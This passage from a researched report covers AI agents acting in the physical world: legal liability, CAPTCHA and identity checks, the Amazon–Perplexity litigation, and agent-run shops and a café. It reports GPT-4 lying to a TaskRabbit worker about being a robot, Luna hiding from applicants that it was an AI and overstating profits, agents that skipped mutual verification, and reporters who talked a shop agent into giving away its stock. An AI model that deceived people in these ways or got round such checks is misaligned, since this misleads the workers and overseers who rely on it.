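To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers who ignore commonly known risks, meaning they could be held liable without a guilty mind. Knowingly bypassing an AI model's safeguards could also become an offence. For developers, he suggests strict liability when their agents endanger society as a whole, and an approach from Australian law that infers a company's state of mind from its systems and policies. He rejects punishing the AI, partly because a user could open a new chat and start again with an identical copy.

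Strict liability makes more sense for users than for workers. The user chooses the agent, gives it money and can switch it off. Holding an unknowing worker liable would punish the person with the least information. Krook's alternative, a duty to take reasonable care, is fairer because a worker could meet it by refusing a job that looks suspicious.

### Who employs the worker

Employment law also requires the hiring party to be a legal person. Software can't owe wages, so a worker has to bring any claim against the agent's principal, a company or the platform. JURIST lists the developer who built the agent, the owner of the account and the platform as possible parties to the contract, and notes that RentAHuman avoids the question by talking about agents that "hire". For the village banner, the worker can trace the account to the association, which owes the $30. If an agent registered itself,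 the worker has much less information about who owes the money.

Whether the worker counts as an employee depends largely on control, and courts disagree about how much is enough. In 2021, the UK Supreme Court found that Uber drivers were "workers" with a right to the minimum wage. In January 2026, an appeals court in Amsterdam reached the opposite conclusion about similar drivers. The JURIST commentary argues that agents strengthen the case for employment because they specify a job so exactly that they leave the worker no room for judgement. This seems right for someone who takes instructions from an agent all day. It is less convincing for a single errand, because a customer who asks for a straight banner and a photograph has specified the result but not how to hang the banner.

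If the agent runs the mug shop and needs an assistant every Saturday, the company will probably have to employ her. In the United States, somebody must examine her identity and work documents and sign a form to confirm it, which is another task the company's software can't finish alone. An EU directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, presumes that platform workers are employees if the facts show that the platform controls them. It also requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive applies to labour platforms, so it would not by itself stop the mug shop's agent from dismissing its assistant, but the company would be legally responsible for the dismissal.

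## Do identity checks still separate agents from human customers?

The director of a British mug company has to prove her identity once. Her agent can then order stock and book couriers in the company's name, and suppliers deal with a registered company that has a verified director and a valid card. The identity check identifies a human who is responsible for the company, but doesn't show whether a human or an agent places its orders.

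A provider can use checks to establish four different things about a customer:

- whether a human is present at that moment
- whether the customer is unique, so that one person can't hold ten accounts
- who the customer is
- who will answer for the order, by paying for it and dealing with any complaint or lawsuit

An agent that uses its principal's verified account satisfies the last two without deceiving anyone. When the village secretary's agent orders a banner through the association's account, the association is the customer and will owe the money. Only a test for human presence, most commonly a CAPTCHA, could tell the agent from the secretary.

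### Puzzles for people

A CAPTCHA is a test designed to be easy for people and hard for programs. Websites put one before a sign-up form or a checkout, often when the visitor's behaviour looks automated. Early versions showed distorted letters. Later ones ask visitors to pick out pictures, drag a slider or put tiles in order. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 scores visitors on how they behave instead of showing a puzzle.

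Purpose-built software could solve some CAPTCHAs before general agents could. Tom's Hardware's *AI researchers demonstrate 100% success rate in bypassing online CAPTCHAs* describes a 2024 study in which an image-recognition program passed every reCAPTCHA v2 test. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), which left out the easiest kinds of puzzle, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles and every agent solved far fewer.

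Somewhat newer models got through about half the time. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of reCAPTCHA v2 tests and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 56%. GPT-5 did much worse because it reasoned for so long that the tests timed out. *COGNITION* (2025) reports an average first-try success rate of 42.3% across models and puzzle types. Models reliably and cheaply solved puzzles that mainly require recognising objects.

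*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent results, from tests of eight models on ten kinds of puzzle. This table shows the average success rates of the three best models.

| Setting | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary puzzles on a clean page | 90% | 74% | 70% |
| The same puzzles on a cluttered page | 79% | 66% | 70% |
| Harder versions of five kinds | 62% | 24% | 37% |
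| Eight kinds, with the clicks and drags also checked | 24% | 45% | 26% |

The rows cover different puzzles, so comparing them understates the decline. On the five kinds of puzzle that the researchers made harder, Claude Opus 4.6 solved almost 98% of the ordinary versions, and its success rate fell by 36 percentage points on the harder ones. It fell even more when the record of clicks and drags was also checked. On the eight kinds in the last row, the model found the right answer 88% of the time when only the answer counted.

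Websites could therefore detect agents better by watching how visitors solve a puzzle than by making the puzzle harder. But Song and colleagues built these puzzles and rules for a simulated environment, and commercial systems also use other information. A rule that rejects clumsy agents may also reject a person with a tremor. The three companies have released stronger models since the study, so today's agents probably do better.

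An agent can also have a CAPTCHA puzzle solved for it. *Broken Gates* (2026) tested commercial solving services and found a nearly perfect success rate on puzzles, but only 23% on average against reCAPTCHA v3. An agent can also ask a person for help, as GPT-4 did with a TaskRabbit worker in a 2023 test. The person it works for can solve the puzzle too, if she is willing, and some agent products hand her the browser to do so. A pass then shows that a human was present for a few seconds, but she may be gone by the time the agent places the order.

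CAPTCHAs put off real customers. United Nations University cites a case study in which the share of visitors who completed a sign-up form rose from 48% to 64% after the site replaced its CAPTCHA with invisible spam detection. Other sites may lose fewer people, but a business has to weigh the customers it loses against the agents the test stops.

### How much a test filters

Suppose that 10,000 customers try to open an account with a shop, and 5% of them are agents. The shop's test admits 95% of the 9,500 people and 30% of the 500 agents. It therefore lets in 9,025 people and 150 agents, and the agents' share of those admitted is

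150 ÷ (9,025 + 150) ≈ 1.6%.

If agents improve until 90% of them pass, the share becomes

450 ÷ (9,025 + 450) ≈ 4.7%,

which is almost the same as having no test. The shop now turns away 475 people to keep out 50 agents.

All these figures are invented, but they show why a test can fail before agents do as well as people. A low pass rate doesn't protect the shop for long if customers can try again. With five independent attempts, an agent that passes 30% of the time gets in with probability

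1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83,

or 83% of the time. Nearly every person gets in too, and agents then make up 4.2% of those admitted.

As with the banner order, real attempts aren't fully independent. In the study by Song and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 restored scrambled tiles 96.5% of the time, but its success rate fell to zero when its actions also had to look right. More attempts at that puzzle probably wouldn't have helped. But if the site offers a different kind of puzzle each time, the agent only needs to get one it is good at. Shops can limit attempts, although that also locks out people who struggle with the puzzles.

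Binding each account to one accountable person avoids the retry problem. If the secretary's agent applies five times with her passport, a shop that keeps proper records can see that all five applications are for the same person. It can refuse her a second account and enforce any earlier ban. Even a thousand copies of the agent would share her account, her spending limit and her history of complaints. To get a fresh start, the agent would need to find another person, which is much harder than getting a few more seconds of computing time.

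This approach depends on how well the shop can identify people and how willing those people are to lend their names to someone else. The shop doesn't have to guess whether software is involved.

### Telephone numbers

To verify a telephone number, a provider sends a six-digit code to that number and asks the customer to enter it. The correct code shows that the customer can read messages sent to the number. Software can easily copy the code, so the check only stops an agent that can't get the message. The secretary can read the code out to her agent, or she may already have given the agent access to her messages.

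The check is more useful for limiting how many accounts one customer can open, because each number costs money. In December 2025, researchers at the University of Cambridge launched an index of what sellers charge to verify a fake account by text message. The average price was about 10 cents in Britain and nearly $5 in Japan. At these prices, a million accounts would be expensive for a spammer, but an agent that needs only one to order a banner would pay very little.

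### Documents and faces

Banks, payment companies and some marketplaces have to know more about their customers. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, the customer usually photographs a passport or driving licence. Software reads the details, may compare them with official or commercial databases, and looks for signs of forgery. Many passports also have a chip that a phone can read. The issuing country digitally signs the data on the chip, so changing the data invalidates the signature. The provider then compares the customer's name with lists of people it must not serve.

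The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products that check identity documents, using both genuine and fake ones, and found that the products' accuracy varied widely. Such tests measure how well a product catches forgeries, which matters if an agent or a criminal invents a customer. But if a real person agrees to let an agent use her genuine passport, even a perfect forgery detector should accept it.

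A customer may present a genuine passport that belongs to someone else, so many providers add a liveness check. The customer looks into the camera, and software tries to determine whether the image shows a living face or a photograph, mask or screen. Some providers also ask the customer to turn her head or follow a light. The software then compares her face with the photograph in the passport.

In 2023, the US standards agency NIST published tests of 82 liveness programs on nine kinds of fake. Some programs caught two or three kinds well, but none caught all nine. Artificial video has become much more convincing since then, and detection software has also changed, so those results are a poor guide to today's products. They also don't measure how often agents pass identity checks. An agent has no face of its own, so it would have to impersonate someone or involve a real person.

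Liveness checks are therefore a serious obstacle for an agent with no human to help it, but a minor one for the secretary's agent. Once she has looked at her phone for ten seconds, the provider has good evidence of who she is, and her agent could place orders through the account for the next year without her repeating the check.

A provider can ask for the customer's face or fingerprint more often, as ChatGPT Wallet does before every purchase. Providers could limit these checks to expensive or risky orders, since people who have to approve every small purchase may stop reading what they approve.

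### Electronic identity cards

National electronic identity schemes use cryptographic keys instead of photographed documents. Estonia's identity card has a chip with secret keys, which the holder unlocks with a PIN. When she logs in to a service, the service sends the card a random number, which the card signs. The service checks the signature against a certificate that links the key to her name. A second PIN lets her sign contracts.

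These schemes can identify a person very reliably, but they depend on sound technology and on holders who understand what they approve. In 2017, Estonia suspended the certificates of about 760,000 cards after researchers found a flaw in the chips. A model can't produce a valid signature by guessing, so the number of puzzles it can solve is of little use in predicting whether it will pass these checks. But if the secretary connects her card and enters her PIN, her agent can continue from the page she has opened.

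Each EU member state must offer its residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet is meant to let people prove one fact without handing over a whole document. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) explains that zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, could let someone show that she is over 18 without giving her date of birth. This protects her privacy, but a wine shop that accepted the proof would learn less about who is responsible for the order. The shop would still need her payment details and an address.

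### Proof of personhood

Proof-of-personhood schemes try to establish that each account belongs to a different human, without necessarily identifying that human. The best known is World, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb and compares the patterns with those of people already enrolled. If there is no match, the person receives a digital credential that she can later use to prove she is one of the enrolled humans without revealing which one.

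An iris-based credential would be useful to a website that gives each person one vote or one free sample. It would be less useful to a courier company, because it doesn't identify the person to bill. The scheme also can't stop people from selling or lending their credentials, however accurately it compares irises.

Agents make it harder to say what "unique" means. As *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) points out, the designers of these schemes wanted to guarantee one account per person, whereas an agent's uniqueness has to come from its model, its operator and its claimed capabilities. The secretary could start fifty copies of an agent in a minute, and it's unclear whether a shop should count them as one customer or fifty. It would be simpler to count the humans behind them. If each credential holder could run three agents, for example, the shop would limit agents without having to detect them.

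### Agents that identify themselves

An agent could also identify itself as an agent. Browsers send websites a line of text that names the software, but any program can send any name. A more reliable method is for the agent to sign its web requests with its operator's secret key, so that the website can use the matching public key to confirm which operator they came from. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent already signs its requests.

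If a signature covers only a name, an eavesdropper can copy and reuse it. *AI Identity* (2026) contrasts an ordinary access token, which anyone who captures it can reuse, with one that requires a new signature for each request. Each signature covers the requested address, the time and a number that the agent uses only once. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the secret key. The paper also describes credentials that name both the agent and its owner, so that a business can trace an action to a human.

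The website also has to check what the owner has allowed. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes ownership, which links an agent to the human responsible for it, from delegation, which gives the agent temporary permission to act. In its example, Alice lets her agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The village secretary could issue a permission for $150 of printing that expires on the day of the fair.

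Payment companies are building similar systems. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants verify an agent, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what the user authorised in signed "mandates", each tied to a particular transaction. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes both protocols. It also describes work by Lan and colleagues, who added protections to Google's protocol against reusing a mandate or applying it in the wrong context, which might otherwise be possible when many transactions run at once.

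Spending limits have the same problem with simultaneous orders. Suppose three copies of the secretary's agent each try to spend $60. Every order is below her $150 limit, but together they cost $180. *Provable Authority* proposes a system that reserves the money for each payment against a total limit before allowing it. The first two orders would reserve $120, and the system would refuse the third.

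Businesses would also need somewhere to check these credentials. A supplier that doubts a new company can telephone it, meet the manager or ask for a notarised signature. *How to Count AIs* (2026) notes in its proposal for companies run by AIs that none of these methods works with an agent. It suggests a public registry modelled on the certificates that browsers use to verify websites, and expects each check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds. Nobody has built this registry, and its value would depend on how carefully it verified the owners.

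The finance industry calls identity checks on agents "know-your-agent". *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) lists several standards and a NIST project on agent identity, but warns that many companies issue agent identifiers in their own formats and that an identity credential doesn't establish how reliable the agent is. For example, a print shop could know whose agent placed an order and still be given the wrong size, such as a banner length of 30 metres instead of three.

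Identity checks also work only if the agents carry them out. *Toward Web 4.0* cites an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which language-model agents that were supposed to verify each other occasionally agreed not to. Ordinary software around the model should therefore enforce the check, so that the agents can't skip it.

Signed requests identify only agents whose operators choose to sign. A visitor without a signature may be a person or an undeclared agent, since people's browsers don't sign their requests either. Honest operators need some reason to sign, such as faster checkout or fewer CAPTCHAs. If merchants use the signatures mainly to turn agents away, operators have a good reason not to sign.

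### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon wants agents to identify themselves, and it turns many of them away. In August 2025, it restricted AI tools from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in its robots.txt file, according to PPC Land. This file lists the parts of a site that automated visitors should avoid, but they can ignore it. Amazon was also testing its own "Buy For Me" feature, which buys products from other companies' websites.

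The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, whose Assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account. In a letter dated 31 October, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had refused to make its agent act transparently in the store, as Amazon's Conditions of Use require. Amazon sued in November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Wins Court Order Blocking Perplexity’s AI Shopping Bots* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a judge temporarily barred Comet from making purchases on Amazon. The judge found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission, even if it had the user's.

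On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. It was the first federal appeals court to address whether agents that act for users can legally access online platforms, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The anti-hacking law that Amazon relied on applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation. The court treated the Assistant as a tool and concluded that the user was the one who accessed Amazon.

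The decision depended on how Comet works. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions for using the site. Only the user's computer communicates with Amazon. Perplexity compared this to a browser that fills in a customer's address, while Amazon argued that an agent does much more. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court didn't choose between these arguments.

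The court left open whether it would rule differently on a more autonomous agent, or on one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. Many agents use a browser on their maker's servers, so their makers can't count on the same protection. The ruling also covered only the anti-hacking laws, so Amazon can still argue that an agent's maker or user has broken its terms of service.

On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the trial judge indicated at a hearing on 20 November that at least one claim about actions by Perplexity's own employees might be viable.

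By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling concerned a browser that ran on the user's own machine and contacted Amazon from there, so Amazon may have a stronger case if the assistant works differently on iPhones and iPads. No court has made a final decision on the whole dispute.

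Amazon doesn't need a court's permission to block an agent it detects. In September, it began showing a warning to people who sent Meta's new assistant, Muse, to shop in its store. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta had declined to remove Amazon from Muse. Amazon complained that the agent didn't identify itself and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, and that it securely stores whatever users share.

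Better identity checks wouldn't settle these disputes, because Amazon can already see the names, cards and past orders on the customers' accounts. It objects to the software that customers use, and to losing control over what they see when they shop. An agent can therefore be unable to buy something even when the customer it acts for is fully identified and wants the purchase.

### What the checks stop on each route

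In the table below, an unwitting principal is someone whose account, card or device an agent uses without their knowledge. An agent with no principal may have money but has no person's or organisation's account to use. A dagger (†) marks a judgement based on providers' terms, their documentation or the law, rather than on tests or an observed case.

| Route | Whom the check identifies | When it applies | Stops an agent with a consenting principal? | With an unwitting principal? | With no principal? |
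|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring through a marketplace for agents | Holder of an e-mail address, then whoever pays | Registration and payment | No† | Only if she has to approve the payment† | Not at registration† |
| Online shop | Account holder and cardholder | Login and checkout | Usually not†, but Amazon blocked Muse | Only if her bank or wallet asks her to approve† | CAPTCHAs often don't, but needing a card may† |
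| Courier with a business account | Business and cardholder | Opening the account | No† | Not if the account is already open† | Yes† |
| Delivery of alcohol | Adult who receives it | At the door | Not if an adult is there† | Yes, unless an adult accepts it† | Yes, unless an adult accepts it† |
| Manufacturer | Account holder, and the end user of some controlled parts | Opening the account and reviewing the order | Not for ordinary parts† | Rarely for ordinary parts† | Sometimes, if staff review the account† |
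| Cloud laboratory | Organisation that signs the contract | Before the first run | Not for agreed work† | Not if the agent has her login† | Yes† |
| DNA supplier that screens orders | Customer and institution | Accepting the customer, and again if it flags an order | Not if the institution can justify the order† | Perhaps only if the supplier flags the order† | Yes† |
| Connected device | Owner of the linked account | Linking the device, and sometimes entering a PIN | No† | Often not, if the agent already has access† | Usually†, but models have broken into laboratory equipment |
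| Leased robot | Customer who signs and pays | Signing the lease | No† | Probably, when she has to sign† | Yes† |
| UK company | Directors and people with significant control | Forming the company, then opening a bank account | Not once they have verified their identities† | Yes, if she has to verify her identity† | Yes† |

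## What have agents brought about in the physical world so far?

The best-documented physical results have come from agents whose principals wanted them to succeed and could clear most identity checks for them. Typically, a company gives an agent an account, some money and people to help, then publishes what happened. The GPT-5 laboratory study and the robot trials both worked this way. The errands on RentAHuman are harder to interpret because the listings don't show who chose them.

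Shops run by agents offer better evidence on some points, because the agents deal with real suppliers, workers and officials for months, and reporters can visit. But the company that built the agent often also pays the rent, and its staff are usually nearby when something goes wrong.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

In the most famous case, which involved almost no physical action, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit to get a CAPTCHA solved. This happened before OpenAI released the model in March 2023, while the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, was testing whether it could acquire resources and act on its own. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot, and solved the puzzle after GPT-4 said no and claimed to have a visual impairment.

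The evaluators were heavily involved in this episode, though people often retell it as a model hiring a human on its own initiative. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher carried out its actions on websites. The evaluators also provided the account and pointed the model towards TaskRabbit. When they prompted it to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot.

The evaluators were therefore using the model to place an order. GPT-4 itself contributed the conversation, including the lie. The test showed that a model could already persuade a suspicious worker to continue, though it involved only one worker. It didn't show that the model could find a worker, open an account or pay without help.

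### A fridge in Anthropic's office

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claudius could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Claudius's e-mail tool couldn't send real e-mails. Its messages to wholesalers went to Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, whose staff played the wholesaler and restocked the fridge. Claudius decided what to buy, and people bought it and carried it in. This was delegated action, because Anthropic had set only the general goal of running a profitable shop.

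Claudius was good at finding products. When someone asked for Chocomel, a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch products, according to Anthropic. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others ordered what Claudius called "specialty metal items," and the cubes were delivered to the office.

It was worse at making money. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a fridge where employees could take the same drink for free, and it kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Customers talked it into discount codes and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It also offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who by one customer's estimate made up 99% of its customers. A shop that adds a third to its costs and then takes a quarter off the price earns

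4/3 × 3/4 = 1

times what it paid, which leaves nothing for any other expense.

Claudius also lost track of what it was, and at one point told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. No delivery could follow from that message unless a person decided to make one. The episode shows why an agent's own report that something physical has happened, or will happen, is weak evidence.

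Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. Claudius now ran on newer Claude models and had better stock records, a browser and a second agent as its manager. It also expanded to New York and London. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to ordinary procedures, such as making Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered a customer. The manager agent helped less because it approved far more requests for lenient treatment than it refused.

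Claudius was still easy to lead into mistakes. When an employee reported shoplifting, it tried to hire him as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The mistake went no further because a member of staff would have had to arrange the hiring.

### A newspaper's vending machine

In late 2025, the Wall Street Journal let a version of Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom, with hardware and software from Andon Labs. This was a harder test than serving Anthropic's employees, who were mostly friendly customers, because the reporters tried to persuade the agent to give away its stock.

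Reporters systematically manipulated an AI agent into giving away everything it had, and the business it ran went bankrupt, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Il Sole 24 Ore's *Andon Market opens in San Francisco* reports that the agent also gave away a PlayStation 5. The losses came to hundreds of dollars.

A person still had to stock the machine, and the reporters took the goods out. The agent's decisions are harder to classify. It had authority to set prices, so a price of zero was arguably within its powers, but it was serving the customers' wishes at its principal's expense. Human shopkeepers also get asked for free snacks, but they can usually keep refusing for longer than a few weeks. For anyone who gives an agent money, whose interests it serves matters more than whether it can find a supplier.

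### A gathering in a park

Agents have also caused physical events without buying anything. AI Village, a project of the non-profit Sage, gives several agents their own computers and a group chat and lets the public watch. In 2025, the organisers asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. About two dozen people came to the celebration in Dolores Park, San Francisco, that June.

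The organisers chose the goal of holding a gathering, and the agents worked out most of the details and publicised the event online. A human volunteer hosted it. Two dozen people travelled across a city to attend, without being paid. They came partly because agents had invited them, so the turnout is a poor guide to how many people would come to an ordinary event planned by software.

### A shop on Union Street

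In April 2026, Andon Labs tried having an agent run a business with rent and wages. The company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district and gave the shop to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to SFist's *New Boutique In SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run By AI* (2026), the only conditions were that Luna turn a profit and spend less than $100,000. Luna had a company credit card, internet access, a telephone line, e-mail and a view through the shop's cameras.

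Luna, an AI agent running a shop in San Francisco, chose the shop's concept, stocked board games, books, candles and tote bags, and set the prices. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Luna also commissioned a muralist to paint its logo. Bloomberg covered the shop soon after it opened in *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The Ukrainian site bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект* summarises Bloomberg's reporting that Luna found contractors and painters on the review site Yelp, gave them instructions by telephone, paid them and left a review.

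The painting is one of the clearest physical effects of an agent so far. Andon Labs had asked for a shop, and Luna decided how it should look, found people to do the work and paid them. This was delegated action, since it was all within Luna's instructions, but Luna had far more freedom than an agent asked to order a particular banner. The contractors provided the skill, and they could have asked questions or quit.

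Hiring staff took longer and went less smoothly. Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed applicants by telephone and chose two full-time workers. Resident's *When AI Runs a Store and Reality Rewrites the Rules* (2026) reports that Luna also tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. That person couldn't have worked at the store in San Francisco, so the attempt suggests that Luna either mishandled a website or failed to check for an obvious problem. A single secondary report is weak evidence for either explanation.

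Luna also got the shop ready for opening day but didn't schedule anyone to work, according to SFist. Later it assigned too few people to a busy weekend and changed the rota after a discussion with the team, bzh.life reports. It also ordered too many kinds of scented candle. A new human manager might make most of these errors once. Leaving opening day unstaffed was the serious one, because the shop couldn't sell anything without someone there to open it.

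### Who signed, and who was told

Several steps depended on Andon Labs being a legal person. The company signed the lease, at $7,500 a month, and obtained the permits, and it employs the staff. Fortune (2026) quotes its assurance that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone", followed by "For now." If Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs handle the worker's pay.

Luna told Sherwood News, "I own and operate Andon Market", and said it had a board of advisers at Andon Labs. It is wrong about owning the shop, because software can't own one. Its mention of advisers is misleading about the company's role, because Andon Labs can cancel Luna's credit card or replace its model with a newer one, powers that advisers don't normally have over a client.

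According to bzh.life, Luna didn't always tell job applicants that it was an AI. When one applicant apologised for not being able to see the interviewer's face and noted that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, daily.dev's summary of Andon Labs' own post, reports that Luna chose not to disclose that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would hurt its chances of hiring.

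The two accounts are compatible, since Luna may not have told some applicants but admitted it to the one who remarked on the camera. The second account is more troubling, because Luna would have withheld a fact when applicants cared about it. Applicants could at least find out later that Andon Labs was their employer.

### Claims of profit and a falling balance

The first reports on whether Luna's shop was profitable conflicted. Business Today's *Meet Mona, the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) described it as "reportedly profitable" at the end of April, but the Bloomberg report, published six days earlier, put the loss at about $13,000. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders called unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*.

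*On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name written 13 days after the shop opened, claims that the shop has growing revenue, a book club and consignment deals with local artists, who are paid only after their work sells. The post also concedes that curiosity about AI brings people in once and won't keep the shop going through a three-year lease.

By Luna's own estimate, the shop needed about $500 a day to break even. If this means sales, a 30-day month brings in

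$500 × 30 = $15,000,

and the rent takes half. The remaining $7,500 has to pay for the goods, two full-time workers and the use of the model. Two wages in San Francisco would take most or all of it, so the estimate looks too low unless Luna left out some of the costs that Andon Labs was paying.

In September, an SFGate reporter visited the shop on a sunny weekday afternoon and found no other customers. Screens there showed that $60,000 of the original $100,000 was left and that revenue was far below the cost of the model's tokens. The reporter called the stock a hodgepodge of white elephant gifts in the article, which Slashdot quotes at length.

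The balance had fallen by $40,000 in about five months. Rent alone would have come to

5 × $7,500 = $37,500,

which leaves only $2,500, plus whatever the shop sold, for the stock, the decorators and the wages. Andon Labs was therefore probably paying some of these bills separately, in which case the true loss was larger than the screens suggested. At any rate, nothing in the September figures supports the April claim of profit.

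The reporter also tried to buy a can of Olipop, a brand of soda. The clerk wasn't allowed to sell it and pointed the reporter to a telephone, where Luna at first replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. Luna then entered the sale, and the reporter tapped a card. The agent had taken over a task that the clerk could do faster, but it still needed a person to fill the fridge.

### A dismissal

In August, Luna fired a worker. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgot it, and acted only after somebody reminded it. SFGate adds that the worker had also left their post and charged snacks to the shop's card.

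Many human managers would have acted sooner on such a record. The case is a less impressive example of an agent's power because Andon Labs was the worker's legal employer and only the company could end the contract. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human Employee*, calls the shop a marketing tool with no other clear purpose and admits that reporting on the dismissal helps the marketing.

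Accounts still differ on how much people decide for Luna. SFGate's reporter wrote that humans had to "rubber stamp" any decision Luna made, while *On Running a Real Business* lists decisions that it says no human approved beforehand. Both may be partly right. Luna may order candles freely but need approval to dismiss someone, and approval may have become more common after the early mistakes.

Felix Carson, the clerk, told *IEEE Spectrum* that he was almost running the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. Luna, the AI, tracks deliveries and writes to suppliers, while the staff do the physical work. When Luna tells him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignores the instruction to avoid leaving the sales floor unattended.

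Luna also examines photographs of the shop. It repeatedly mistakes an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and asks Carson to pick it up. A person would make this mistake only once, because touching the cover would reveal it. Carson can easily ignore the request, but a stranger instructed by message might try to follow it and damage the floor. Even so, Carson called Luna a "decent manager" and praised its flexibility about time off.

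### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its second business, Andon Café in Stockholm, in mid-April 2026. An agent called Mona, then running on Google's Gemini, had a budget of just over $21,000. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs told the Associated Press that Mona had basic instructions to run the café profitably, be friendly and easygoing, work out the details itself and ask for any new tools it needed.

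Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?*, which carries the agency's report, says that Mona then set up contracts for electricity and internet, obtained permits for food handling and outdoor seating, advertised for staff on LinkedIn and Indeed, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. The café's lead agent also screened applications, interviewed people by telephone and made the job offers, according to Fortune. Baristas made the coffee, so this was delegated action, as with the painting of Luna's shop, but on a larger scale because a public authority also had to accept the agent's submissions.

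But an agent can't hold a permit or a lease. Andon Labs signed the lease for the café's space at Norrbackagatan 48, according to its own account, *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* reports that the café's website names a Swedish limited company, Vectorview AB, as the operator.

Another obstacle in Sweden is that many public services and banks ask people to log in and sign with BankID, an electronic identity that belongs to one person. As with Estonia's identity card, a human has to provide it, even if an agent fills in the rest of the form. Euronews (2026) reports, based on Andon Labs' account, that Mona "secured permits", but people may have helped a good deal. Mona probably found out which permits the café needed and prepared the applications, with a person available for any step that required an identity.

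People also helped every day. An Andon Labs employee nearby handled the till and the technical side, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). Andon Labs also employed the baristas. The founder told Fortune that the café had passed a labour inspection, which is a good sign for the arrangement. However, Mona often messaged the baristas outside working hours, which is frowned upon in Sweden.

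### Eggs, napkins and bread

The café soon became best known for Mona's orders. In the first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. When the staff said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes this from Andon Labs, along with an order for 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes. Mona meant to use them in fresh sandwiches because fresh tomatoes had been spoiling too fast. The baristas displayed the oddest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

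Mona also bought 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits. On some days it ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Petersson blamed the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. She explained that the agent loses track of an old order once it drops out of the window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

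Her explanation fits the repeated purchases and missed bread orders. Requiring the agent to consult a stock list before each purchase would prevent many of these mistakes, much as Claudius improved once it had to check prices. Memory explains the eggs and tomatoes less well. Mona reasoned correctly about spoilage when it chose canned tomatoes, but it apparently didn't consider how they would work in a sandwich.

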